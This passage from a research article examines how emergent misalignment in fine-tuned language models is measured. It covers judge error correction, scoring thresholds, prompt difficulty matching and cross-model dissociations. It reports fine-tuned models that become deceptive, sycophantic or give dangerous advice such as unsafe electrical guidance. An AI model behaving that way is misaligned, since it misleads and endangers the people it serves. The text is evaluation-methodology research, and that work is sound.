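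When a behavior is rare, missed cases distort the log-odds less, because missing a constant share of them lowers both rates by about the same factor. False alarms distort the log-odds more. Lowering specificity from 0.99 to 0.95 shrinks the measured rise by less than one percentage point, but it distorts the log-odds as much as missing 70% of the cases does.

A judge's error rates can also change as the model is trained, and then the simple formula fails. Suppose a model is sycophantic 20% of the time both before and after fine-tuning, but its flattery becomes more blatant, so the judge's sensitivity rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the judge's specificity stays at 0.99, the measured rate of sycophancy rises from 10.8% to 18.8%.

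### Correcting the measured rates

Epidemiologists face the same problem with imperfect medical tests. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen solved the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the judge that measured 8.25% with a sensitivity of 0.3, this gives (0.0825 − 0.01) / 0.29, or 25%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to apply the formula to LLM judges. People label a calibration set of answers, and researchers estimate the judge's sensitivity from the answers labeled positive and its specificity from those labeled negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to choose calibration labels that narrows the interval.

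The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Suppose a researcher has 400 scored answers and a calibration set of 50 misaligned and 50 acceptable ones. A corrected estimate of 25% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way if the judge's sensitivity is 0.9, and about 16 points if it is 0.3. At the lower sensitivity, the researcher could not reliably distinguish a rise of 20 points from a much smaller one.

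Their example is a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 5.3% tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from the specificity estimate, which was based on only 32 people without HIV.

The formula can also return an estimate below 0% or above 100%. This means the assumed error rates do not fit the measured rate, perhaps because the calibration answers differed from those in the study.

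Correcting a score of zero also can't recover the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns in deployed transaction agents and flagged nothing in one batch. The paper concludes that a near-zero measured rate tells us nothing about the true rate. That is right when the judge's sensitivity is unknown, but when it is known, the rule of three still gives an upper bound. If a judge flags none of 400 independent samples, the bound is 0.75% for a judge that catches every case and about 2.5% for one that catches 30% of them.

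*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that calibrating a judge once and reusing the result can produce badly wrong estimates. Two LLM judges decided whether two models had answered exam questions correctly. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. On math questions, the same judge's values were 0.52 and 0.40. In one comparison, reusing one model's calibration for the other produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. The resulting bias grows in proportion to 1/J, so it is largest for judges with a low J, which most need correcting.

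Anyone testing a dissociation therefore needs to calibrate the judge separately for each behavior, and for the model before and after fine-tuning. Fiedler also examines an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the rate people found in a labeled sample of the model's own answers and refines that rate using the judge's scores on the remaining answers. In simulations, PPI++ performed much better than the Rogan-Gladen formula when J was low, though it generally needs labels for every model.

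### Identical answers, different rates

Several researchers have kept a set of answers fixed and changed only the scoring. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this with answers from a Llama-3.1-8B model they had fine-tuned on unpopular aesthetic preferences. They varied the judge and whether an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned.

| Judge | Only scores below 30 count | A score of 30 also counts |
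|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.0% | 12.9% |

For a model trained on a legal dataset, changing only whether a score of exactly 30 counted moved the rate from 26.9% to 42.0%, because the judge had given that score to about 15% of the coherent answers.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found the same clustering with a different judge, Qwen2.5-72B. Across 2,100 answers from one fine-tuned model, the judge gave only ten different alignment scores, all multiples of five. More than four fifths of the answers scored either 20 or 30, so the misalignment rate mostly depended on which of these two adjacent scores the judge gave.

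The standard procedure averages over the judge's possible scores, which largely solves the boundary problem. When Gupta and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini, the legal rate was 32.7% under either rule. But the method works only if the judge produces a number such as 85 as a single token. Nadaf's judge produced one digit at a time, so the method would have recorded a coherence score of 85 as 8 and discarded every answer without an error message.

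Changing the judge can affect scores even more than changing the boundary. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, a 2026 blog post, reports scores from three judges for about 400 answers by a model trained on risky financial advice. GPT-4o flagged 9.85% of them, GPT-OSS flagged 5.75%, and Llama-3.1-8B flagged 0.50%. The author also checked 100 answers by hand and found that GPT-4o was usually right when it flagged an answer but missed some misaligned ones. The other two judges were more conservative. One person labeled the answers and deliberately included many borderline ones, so the check cannot establish each judge's overall error rate.

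These experiments all measured one broad misalignment rate. They show that sensitivity can differ greatly between judges, but they don't show whether one judge's sensitivity differs between deception and sycophancy. It could still differ, because changing the rubric changes the measurement, much as changing the judge does.

Some false alarms come from the test items. Gupta and colleagues audited DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios with a reported 97.1% agreement with human labels. In 27 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact that the judge was given. One prompt asked for a flyer advertising "guaranteed overseas internships" without mentioning that the internships did not exist. A model that wrote the flyer would count as deceptive even though it could not have known the claim was false. Such flaws raise the measured rate of deception without affecting a sycophancy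 test.

### How well EMERGE's judges agree with a person

Domingues and colleagues validated their two judges, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, separately for each behavior. One person labeled 425 answers without seeing the judges' scores. The researchers used part of this set to choose the judges and the rest to test them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

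| Behavior | Llama-3.1-70B (95% interval) | GPT-4.1-mini (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-human sentiment | 1.00 (1.00 to 1.00) | 0.72 (0.46 to 1.00) |
| Hallucination | 0.71 (0.44 to 0.90) | 0.89 (0.69 to 1.00) |
| Discrimination | 0.61 (0.24 to 0.90) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.65) |
| Sycophancy | 0.61 (0.37 to 0.86) | 0.68 (0.45 to 0.88) |
| Dangerous content | 0.53 (0.00 to 0.86) | 0.70 (0.29 to 1.00) |
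| Abusive content | 0.51 (0.22 to 0.81) | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.90) |
| Deception | 0.44 (0.25 to 0.65) | 0.36 (0.09 to 0.64) |
| CBRN | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.63) | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) |

Each row is based on only 14 to 32 answers, so most of the differences between behaviors could be due to chance. The perfect score for anti-human sentiment is less certain than its interval suggests. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling the labeled answers, and resampling cannot produce a disagreement if the sample contains none. With no errors in 22 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 13%.

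Kappa also doesn't measure how much a judge shrinks a shift, because it depends on how common the behavior is. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 has a kappa of 0.85 if half the answers are misaligned but 0.61 if only 5% are, while its J is 0.85 in both cases. The researchers also deliberately included many refusals, incoherent answers and answers on which earlier judges had disagreed in the labeled set, so the judges are probably more accurate on some kinds of ordinary answers than on this set, and less accurate on others.

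Still, CBRN had both the worst agreement and the smallest average shift, 0.042. If half the labeled CBRN answers were misaligned, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.99 would get a kappa of about 0.30. Correcting for those error rates would raise the average shift to about 0.16, close to the 0.175 for dangerous content. Judging errors could therefore explain the conclusion that fine-tuning hardly affects CBRN, but nobody has measured the error rates needed to confirm this or rule it out.

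The two judges agreed more with each other than with the person, with an average kappa of 0.80 between them. The judges agreed least with each other on sycophancy (0.61) and CBRN (0.69). On abusive content, their kappa with each other was above 0.88, while their kappas with the person were 0.51 and 0.59. The judges may agree more because they make the same mistakes, in which case a second judge is a poor substitute for human labels. The difference in samples could also explain the higher agreement, since the judges were compared on all the answers, while the comparisons with the person used mainly difficult ones.

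### Why a stable ranking of models is not enough

The best evidence in EMERGE's favor is that its results barely depend on the thresholds. Domingues and colleagues recalculated each model's average shift under all fifteen combinations of three coherence thresholds and five misalignment thresholds. The rank correlation with the original ordering averaged 0.984 and never fell below 0.976. With eight models, a correlation of 0.976 means that one neighboring pair swapped places. The sizes of the average shifts were also stable, except for Qwen3.8-27B's, which was almost zero to begin with. Each judge alone put the eight models in the same order.

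This is good evidence that Ministral-3-14B really is more susceptible than Gemma-4-31B. It says much less about whether deception really rises more than CBRN. Suppose that both behaviors rise by 10 points in one model, 20 in another and 40 in a third, and that the judge has a J of 0.89 for deception and 0.29 for CBRN. It will report these rises:

| True rise in both behaviors | Measured rise in deception | Measured rise in CBRN |
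|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 17.8 | 5.8 |
| 40 | 35.6 | 11.6 |

The judge ranks the three models correctly on each behavior and on the average of the two. But all three appear to have become much more deceptive and only slightly more willing to help with weapons. Another judge with the same weakness would reproduce both the correct ranking and the false dissociation.

A more relevant test would be to rank the behaviors within each model and check whether the order stays the same when the threshold or judge changes. Even then, agreement between judges would only rule out errors that they do not share.

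### Answers that the filters remove

Judges also decide which answers enter the calculation. The coherence filter is meant to exclude garbled text, which a judge may score as misaligned, but it can also distort a comparison. Nadaf steered a model toward misalignment. At one strength, 98.1% of answers were coherent and the misalignment rate was 45.4%. At the next strength tested, only 4.7% were coherent and the rate fell to 5.4%, which made the model look less misaligned. But 87.4% of the coherent answers were misaligned. The rate fell because Nadaf divided by all the answers, whereas the standard procedure divides by only the coherent ones.

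Dividing by the number of coherent answers avoids the false recovery but leaves a smaller and possibly unrepresentative sample. If a damaged model can still write "Yes, you're right" but becomes incoherent when writing long instructions, the filter will remove more dangerous content than sycophancy. Fine-tuning lowered the share of coherent answers by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 23 in Ministral-3-14B, but only 0.9 in Gemma-4-31B, so the filter cannot explain much of Gemma-4-31B's profile.

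The coherence judge can also be biased against replies to one behavior's prompts. In some of EMERGE's sycophancy items, the user challenges a correct answer by asking whether the model is sure. Domingues and colleagues at first showed the judge only the challenge, and it tended to mark short replies as incoherent. Scores improved once they included the earlier question and answer.

Refusals can create a dissociation between behaviors that change in exactly the same way. EMERGE counts refusals in the total for dangerous content but excludes them for deception. Imagine 100 prompts of each kind:

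| | Refusals | Misaligned answers | Acceptable answers | Rate with refusals counted | Rate with refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning | 0 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 20% |

The measured rate of the behavior doubles under one method and does not change under the other. Both methods are defensible, but a comparison that mixes them needs to include the number of refusals alongside each rate. In EMERGE, average refusal rates changed by at most 6.3 percentage points, so the effect is probably modest. It could be much larger in jailbreak-tuned models, which are trained to stop refusing.

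Domingues and colleagues checked whether changes in the filtered sample drove their results. They recalculated every shift using only items that had a score both before and after fine-tuning, and the rank correlation with the original shifts was 1.00. This rules out the possibility that the results arose because different items passed the filters before and after fine-tuning. It does not make the two kinds of rate comparable or show what a model would have said on the prompts it refused.

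### Style and narrow errors that count as misalignment

A judge can also mistake a side effect of training for misalignment. In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary, harmless datasets and scored the resulting models with the usual judge prompt. Many of the flagged answers were not actually misaligned. A model trained on fiction answered a practical question about scuba diving in a rambling, theatrical voice. Others replied to ordinary questions with database queries. A model trained on customer-support conversations told a user it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, which is dangerous advice but probably resulted from a lack of knowledge.

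The researchers then described the training data to the judge and told it to ignore such cases, and the measured rates fell. They read samples of the answers and found that the new prompt filtered out the unwanted cases aggressively. This improves specificity but may reduce sensitivity, because a judge told to excuse theatrical answers may excuse one that is also malicious.

These errors will affect scores for some behaviors more than others. A melodramatic style could easily raise scores for abusive content, where the judge assesses tone, but would hardly affect scores for hallucination, where the judge compares the answer with a known fact. Missing knowledge should affect hallucination scores much more than abuse scores. A dissociation between abuse and hallucination might therefore reflect how the training data changed the model's writing style.

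Answers on the subject of the training data cause a similar problem. EMERGE avoids it by removing test items on that subject, while Nadaf excluded the answers themselves. In one experiment, this lowered the misalignment rates of two models from 33.7% and 33.3% to 22.6% and 20.9%, so about a third of the apparent misalignment was the trained behavior itself. A test with many questions about money will pick up more of the trained behavior than one about prejudice, so the exclusion has to apply to every behavior in the comparison.

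### A procedure for each behavior

1. Fix the scoring rules before looking at the results. Record the exact version of the judge, the rubric, the thresholds, whether a score on the threshold counts, and how the calculation treats refusals and incoherent answers. An open-weight judge is preferable because a company can withdraw or alter a hosted one.
2. Test the judge on clear examples of each behavior. Nadaf checked that a known misaligned answer scored near 0 for alignment and a known good one near 100, that a model known to be misaligned reached a rate of at least 15%, and that the unmodified model scored zero. Such checks catch gross failures but not a sensitivity of 0.6.
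3. Draw answers for human labeling separately for each behavior, from the model before and after fine-tuning. Include plenty of answers that the judge did not flag, since that is where the missed cases are.
4. Have at least two people label the answers without knowing which model wrote them or how the judge scored them. If people cannot agree on what counts as sycophancy, the rubric needs work before anyone calibrates a judge against it.
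5. Calculate sensitivity and specificity for each behavior and each version of the model, with confidence intervals, and weight the labeled answers to match the full set.
6. Correct the rates and compare the behaviors again, in percentage points and in log-odds. The intervals should reflect uncertainty in the calibration as well as in the scores.

Skipping the weighting in step 5 can overstate the judge's sensitivity. Suppose a judge flags 80 of 1,000 answers, and people label all 80 flagged answers and 200 of the 920 unflagged ones. They find 76 misaligned answers in the first group and 12 in the second. Without weighting, the judge appears to have caught 76 of 88 misaligned answers, a sensitivity of 86%. But the 200 answers represent all 920 unflagged ones, so the judge missed about 55 misaligned answers, and its sensitivity is about 58%.

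Calibrating the judge takes more labels than most studies collect. Estimating a sensitivity of around 0.5 to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 misaligned answers, and estimating a specificity of 0.99 to within one percentage point takes about 400 acceptable ones. For two behaviors and two versions of a model, the total is roughly 2,000 labels. If a behavior is too rare to yield 100 cases, researchers can add answers from a copy of the model trained directly on that behavior, although those answers may be more blatant and so easier to detect.

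Even without labels, readers can calculate how inaccurate the judge would have to be to explain the gap between the two behaviors. Gemma-4-31B's measured deception rose by 12.3 percentage points and its measured sycophancy by 1.1. If the true rises were equal, J for sycophancy could be at most 0.09, which is barely better than chance. The kappas of 0.61 and 0.68 make that unlikely, so judge error probably does not explain the whole gap in percentage points.

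The gap is more sensitive to judge errors when measured in log-odds. Measured sycophancy started at 5.8%, and false alarms could account for most of that. If the judges wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable answers and caught 90% of sycophantic ones, the true rate of sycophancy rose from about 0.9% to 2.2%. That is a rise of 0.88 in log-odds, larger than the measured 0.70 for deception. But errors in judging deception would mean that its true rise was also larger than 0.70, so either behavior could have risen more after correction.

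The gap between deception and hallucination is harder to explain by judge error. The measured hallucination rate rose only from 22.7% to 22.8%, and false alarms could hide a doubling of the odds only if nearly every flagged answer were a false alarm. That is hard to reconcile with hallucination's kappas of 0.71 and 0.89, the second-best overall agreement after anti-human sentiment.

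## Matching the prompts for difficulty

Even a perfect judge can score only the answers the prompts elicit. Most models will praise a mediocre poem more readily than they will agree with a user's arithmetic mistake. If a study's sycophancy prompts all resemble the arithmetic case, and its deception prompts elicit lies as easily as the poem elicits praise, fine-tuning will seem to raise deception more than sycophancy, even if one disposition drives both behaviors. Part of the gap then comes from the prompts (in the worked model, from a difference in *d*).

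### Why the more discriminating test shows the larger deficit

People with schizophrenia tend to do worse than healthy people on almost every mental task. Researchers looked for the tasks on which patients did worst, hoping to find a specific impairment. Chapman and Chapman, in *Problems in the Measurement of Cognitive Deficit* (1973), argued that artifacts made most of these comparisons hard to interpret. Patients who are equally impaired at everything will still show the largest deficit on the test that best separates able people from less able ones.

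Psychologists call this property discriminating power, and it depends partly on reliability. Suppose patients are truly one standard deviation below healthy people in two skills. Measurement error spreads the scores out without moving the averages, so the measured gap, in standard deviations, equals the true gap multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. If the test of the first skill has a reliability of 0.9 and the test of the second has a reliability of 0.4, the measured gaps will be 0.95 and 0.63, and the first skill will look more impaired even though the true deficits are equal.

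Very easy and very hard items do little to distinguish test-takers, because nearly everyone passes the easy ones and fails the hard ones. In item response theory, the information an item gives about a test-taker is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of passing and *a* is how steeply that probability changes with ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use this measure to pick short sets of informative safety prompts. A prompt on which a model misbehaves half the time gives about 13 times as much information as one with the same *a* on which it misbehaves 2% of the time.

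Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that a surprisingly large number of published findings were artifacts of this kind. They considered the problem equally important in studies of children and brain-damaged patients, and wherever accuracy varies between conditions. Adding a control task does not avoid the problem. Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, warn that a group may do worse on the experimental task than on the control task only because the experimental task discriminates better.

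Chapman and Chapman recommended matching the tasks before comparing them. The tasks should have the same reliability, the same distribution of scores, and items whose difficulties have the same average, variance and distribution. They advised using only healthy people to match the tasks, because including patients could hide the deficit researchers were looking for.

The same applies to language models. If someone picks sycophancy prompts until a fine-tuned model flatters as often as it deceives, the selection itself removes the dissociation. Unmodified models are the counterpart of healthy people, but they are often a poor standard for judging difficulty. In EMERGE they almost never expressed anti-human sentiment, so nearly all of those prompts would look impossibly hard. Models fine-tuned on other data would be a better choice, as long as the model in dispute is not among them.

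### Prompt sets within EMERGE

EMERGE pools several sets of prompts for each behavior. Domingues and colleagues report the headroom-normalized shift for each set, averaged over models and fine-tuning datasets.

| Behavior | Prompt sets | Source collections | Smallest shift | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 2 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.451 |
| Hallucination | 2 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.299 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 6 | 1 | 0.209 | 0.266 |
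| Discrimination | 5 | 1 | 0.205 | 0.262 |
| Sycophancy | 3 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.248 |
| Abusive content | 5 | 4 | 0.144 | 0.243 |
| Dangerous content | 5 | 4 | 0.072 | 0.226 |
| CBRN | 5 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.073 |

Sycophancy shifted by 0.248 on political prompts and by 0.005 on "are you sure?" prompts. The difference of 0.243 is larger than that between the averages of any two behaviors other than deception. Sycophancy would have ranked near the top of the eight behaviors if measured only on the political prompts, and last if measured only on the "are you sure?" prompts.

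Across all 33 sets, the behavior a set belongs to accounts for about 82% of the variation in the average shifts. Most of that comes from deception, where the shifts are unusually high, and CBRN, where they are unusually low. Among the other six behaviors, the figure is about 47%, compared with about 20% if the sets were assigned to behaviors at random.

Deception ranks highest on this scale whichever of EMERGE's existing prompt sets are used, because even its lower set shifted more than any set for another behavior. However, both deception sets come from one benchmark and press the model to deny a fact, so they would tend to agree even if a broader sample of deception prompts gave different results. The six anti-human sets are even more alike, since they all present statements to the model using the same three templates.

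### A harder prompt or a different behavior

The three sycophancy sets test quite different things. In the political set, users state their affiliation and ask a question about politics, and the judge checks whether the model tailors its answer to the user. In another set, which shifted by 0.125, users assert a wrong answer to a factual question. In the "are you sure?" set, the model receives a question and its correct answer, and the user then objects to the answer.

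Difficulty could explain the last set's tiny shift in two opposite ways. Because the correct answer is in plain view, perhaps only a model with a strong disposition to abandon it will do so. Or perhaps abandoning it is so easy that some models did so nearly every time before fine-tuning, and their rate could hardly rise.

The published interval provides some support for the second explanation. It runs from −0.126 to 0.033, much further below the estimate of 0.005 than above it. Headroom-normalized shifts become unstable in this lopsided way when the base rate is close to 100%, because the formula then divides by a very small number. Gemma-3-4B's overall sycophancy base rate of 48% is consistent with a rate of 95% on these prompts and 24% on the other two sets. Very small samples for some datasets could also widen the interval. Base rates for each set would probably settle the question, but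 the paper gives them only for whole behaviors.

As a check, Domingues and colleagues also trained models directly on sycophantic answers. The paper's counts by subject imply that 57 of the 71 test questions were "are you sure?" questions. The average shift on the 71 was 0.38, so fine-tuning can change behavior on these prompts. None of the 71 was political, so the check cannot show whether Gemma-4-31B could learn to flatter partisans, even though its very small shift seemed to suggest that its sycophancy was hard to raise at all.

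The remaining possibility is that deferring to someone's politics and retracting a correct fact are separate behaviors that are both called sycophancy. If a single disposition raises both rates and the two prompt sets differ only in difficulty, both sets should rank models in the same order, apart from noise. If one model is more sycophantic than another about politics but less sycophantic about facts, that would be evidence that a single disposition is not enough to explain both behaviors. A more direct test is to strengthen one kind of sycophancy by steering and measure whether the other changes.

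Dangerous content shows a similar gap. Requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark shifted by 0.226, HarmBench requests with a scenario by 0.072, and HarmBench requests without one by 0.169. Because the last two sets both come from HarmBench, the scenario plausibly explains the difference between them, but the requests themselves also differ. A fair test would present the same requests with and without the scenario.

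Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study of 192 models suggests that some of these prompts differ in more than difficulty. EMERGE takes dangerous-content prompts from HarmBench, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, which all test whether models refuse harmful requests. But when the researchers grouped benchmarks by how each ranked the models, these three were in different groups, which differences in difficulty alone should not cause. HarmBench was grouped with another refusal benchmark, AdvBench with a set of health prompts, and Do-Not-Answer with TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

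Scoring might explain why AdvBench and the health prompts ended up together. They were the only two of the eight benchmarks that used string matching, which looks for set phrases in the answer. In EMERGE, where the same judges scored everything, the AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and plain HarmBench sets had fairly similar average shifts, between 0.165 and 0.203. But similar averages don't show that the same models shifted on each set, so the question is still open.

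### Length, format and resemblance to the training data

Features unrelated to the behavior can also make a prompt easier or harder. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examines why researchers disagree about whether mixing harmless data into fine-tuning prevents emergent misalignment, and finds that much of the disagreement comes from the test. The standard questions are short, and lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment of 7B and 32B Qwen-2.5 models. Prompt length also varies between behaviors. Some of EMERGE's CBRN prompts are adversarial requests of up to 2,000 characters, while others are single exam questions.

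The reported misalignment rate is also highly sensitive to response format, according to Domingues and colleagues' summary of Craig Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025). This fits the sharp rise that Dubiński and colleagues saw when they asked models trained partly on insecure code to write their answers as Python strings.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues changed the subject of the prompts instead of their format. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes, in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They then asked the standard questions in matched pairs, one ordinary and one with a nautical theme. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the ordinary versions produced no misaligned answers. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to a user who wanted to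 make quick money in the maritime industry.

The fishing trip prompt was easier for this model only because of its training data. The two versions would probably be equally difficult for a model trained on insecure code. In the worked model, *d* depends only on the prompts. But when a prompt resembles the training data, *d* also depends on the language model being tested, so estimates from other models will be wrong.

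EMERGE's filter removes test items on the same subject as the training data, but items can resemble that data in other ways. Li and colleagues kept the content of several training sets and changed its form, for example by turning bad medical advice into a function that returned the same bad rule. Models trained on the code versions were on average 52.5% less misaligned on the standard questions. The researchers also found that prompts that allow more freedom in how to answer tend to be closer to advice-style training data. An open-ended deception test and a narrow factual sycophancy test would therefore give different results after training on bad advice, even without any difference between the behaviors.

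*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* gives further examples. A fixed system prompt, a particular formatting token or a repeated phrase can lead a model to learn a behavior only for inputs with that same feature. If one behavior's test prompts include the system prompt from training and another's do not, only the first behavior may seem to have spread.

Surface features of the training answers can mislead researchers too. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky and safe financial advice. The model seemed to recover after just 40 safe examples and then to resist a second round of risky ones, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers equalized the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.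 They focused on one model and one dataset, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. Still, a benign control that shares only its prompts with the harmful dataset may differ from it in answer length as well as in harmfulness.

Rao and colleagues also tried StrongREJECT and saw no strong sign of misalignment, although its prompts produced the largest dangerous-content shift in EMERGE. The difficulty of a prompt set may depend on which models are tested.

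### Wrong answers from lost knowledge

A model may give a wrong answer because it no longer knows the right one. This can raise the measured rate of misaligned behavior even when the model's dispositions have not changed, and it is a separate confound from prompt difficulty.

Domingues and colleagues gave every model tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, none of which needs a judge. They then correlated the change in the average score with the shift in each of the four behaviors that judges score against a reference answer.

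| Behavior | Correlation with capability change | Shift, misaligned data minus benign control |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −0.27 | 0.225 |
| Deception | −0.16 | 0.543 |
| Sycophancy | −0.07 | 0.126 |
| Discrimination | −0.04 | 0.243 |

All four correlations are negative, as expected if lost capability added to the measured misalignment, but they are weak. Even for hallucination, capability accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The models trained on misaligned answers lost 1.36 percentage points of capability on average, while the controls gained 0.14. This difference seems far too small to explain the shifts. Two similar models, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, had almost identical average shifts of 0.217 and 0.220, even though the first lost 5.9 points of capability and the second gained 1.3.

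These checks make a general loss of ability an unlikely explanation, but they are less convincing about specific knowledge. The hallucination prompts are mostly about history and culture, which the capability tests hardly cover. The controls don't solve this problem, because a model trained on wrong answers may learn false things that a model trained on right answers would not. Misalignment can also be mistaken for a loss of ability. Training on wrong legal advice lowered the science score by 10.6 points on average, and some of that drop may be a new habit of choosing wrong answers, which is closer to misalignment than to ignorance.

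Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Because the secure-code control mostly uses different prompts, Domingues and colleagues treat part of this model's insecure-code result as a possible effect of training on code in general.

Comparing the two prompt sets is a better check for deception. In one set, the prompt states the fact that the model then faces pressure to deny, so forgetting cannot explain a lie. Deception rose by 0.400 on that set, nearly as much as the 0.451 on the other set, where the model had to know the facts already. Lost knowledge therefore explains little of the rise in deception. It is an especially poor explanation for Gemma-4-31B, whose capability score rose by 0.3 points.

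The sycophancy results are more ambiguous. A model that agrees with a user's wrong answer may have forgotten the right one, which could account for some of the 0.125 shift on those prompts. The larger shift on political prompts needs another explanation, because a model can tailor an opinion to a user's affiliation without having forgotten anything.

Even with a matched control, the prompts need to be matched for difficulty. The control shows that misaligned answers caused the rise, but if the sycophancy prompts are too hard, sycophancy will stay low in both models and the difference between them will be small.

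### A procedure for matching

1. Collect several prompt sets for each behavior, from different sources. Keep length, answer format and system prompts similar across behaviors, or vary them in the same way for each. To test a suspicious feature, write matched pairs that differ only in that feature, as Dubiński and colleagues did.
2. Remove prompts that cannot bring out the behavior. Li and colleagues told a small model to be evil, gave it 2,000 ordinary prompts, and kept the 822 that drew a clearly evil answer.
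3. Estimate each prompt's difficulty on models that are not under test. To study Gemma-4-31B, researchers could use the 91 fine-tuned versions of the other seven EMERGE models.
4. Choose subsets with the same spread of difficulties, not just the same average. If a third of the deception prompts bring out the behavior in about 10% of answers, a third in 30% and the rest in 50%, the sycophancy prompts should do likewise.
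5. Check knowledge separately. Ask each factual question plainly, without any pressure or false claim, before and after fine-tuning, and repeat the comparison using only the questions the model gets right both times. Report the full results as well, since a deceptive model may also answer plain questions falsely.
6. Compare the variation between behaviors with the variation between prompt sets for the same behavior.

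Steps 3 and 4 risk circularity. Järviniemi and colleagues describe how researchers adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves, then remove one feature and see the misbehavior decline. Some decline is likely whichever feature they remove, because they selected a scenario with an unusually high rate. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by making their adjustments on randomly chosen models and versions of each scenario. Matching can go wrong in the same way. With ten answers per prompt, a prompt whose true rate is 20% will show a rate of 40% or more about one time in eight. Researchers should therefore choose prompts using one batch of answers and compare behaviors using another.

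Steepness is harder to match than difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward typical values. With these assumptions, the 25 prompts that looked steepest in half of their models kept 68% and 76% of their estimated steepness in the other half, in two benchmarks. With only a handful of models, matching on difficulty alone is safer, though steepness may differ.

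Matching also narrows the conclusion a study can support. If the only sycophancy prompts easy enough to match the deception prompts are political, the study compares deception only with political sycophancy.

When researchers can't match the prompts, they can test each behavior at several levels of difficulty. Vision researchers do this with stimuli of graded strength, and *Windows to the soul* describes how the resulting curves help separate a specific deficit in schizophrenia from generally poor performance. In a sycophancy test, the user might first suggest a wrong answer, then insist on it, then claim to be an expert. If fine-tuning makes the model more sycophantic, it should give way under less pressure than before. Researchers can measure how far the whole curve has moved, which depends less on the difficulty of any one prompt.

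A statistical model can also account for differences in difficulty. Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with a separate baseline for every combination of model and scenario, and measured each effect as a change in log-odds from that baseline. This corrects for different baseline rates between prompts, but not for differences in how steeply those rates respond, or for rates that are already at a floor.

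For step 6, prompt sets should count as a sample from all the sets that someone could have written. EMERGE's three sycophancy sets have an average shift of 0.126. Given how much their shifts differ, the 95% interval for the average over similar sets runs from about −0.18 to 0.43, which just reaches the average for deception. Adding more prompts to the same three sets would barely narrow the interval. Eight sets with the same spread would narrow it to about 0.10 on either side of the average.

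## Testing one disposition against several across many models

Even with well-matched prompts, a gap between two behaviors in one model is hard to interpret without testing many models to see how the behaviors usually relate. If deception and sycophancy nearly always rise together, a model in which only one rises is unusual and needs explaining. If they are only loosely related, many models will show such a gap.

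### How correlation sets what counts as an unusual gap

Bates and colleagues illustrate this with police who are looking for a "very unusual" culprit and know their two suspects, Fred and Charlie, only by their scores on two scales. Charlie's scores are both extreme, and Fred's are both fairly close to average. If the scales are unrelated, Charlie is the obvious suspect. But if the scales have a correlation of 0.9, someone with Charlie's score on one should have an extreme score on the other too. Fred's two scores are unremarkable separately but almost never occur together, so the police should arrest Fred.

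The researchers then counted dissociations among patients at risk of language problems. They called a patient dissociated if one score was above average and the other below. If two tests were unrelated, half the patients would meet this definition. Naming objects and naming actions had a correlation of 0.84, and only 20 of 157 patients (13%) were dissociated on them. Understanding and repeating sentences had a correlation of 0.35, and 46 of 130 patients (35%) were dissociated. The same pattern of scores is therefore much more unusual for the two naming tests than for the two sentence tests.

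The same method works for judging the size of a gap. If two measures are each scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of *r*, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − *r*)). Assuming normally distributed scores, a gap of one standard deviation or more occurs in about 2.5% of cases when *r* is 0.9, and in about 30% when *r* is 0.54.

Measurement error alone can turn the first situation into the second. The standard formula is

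observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

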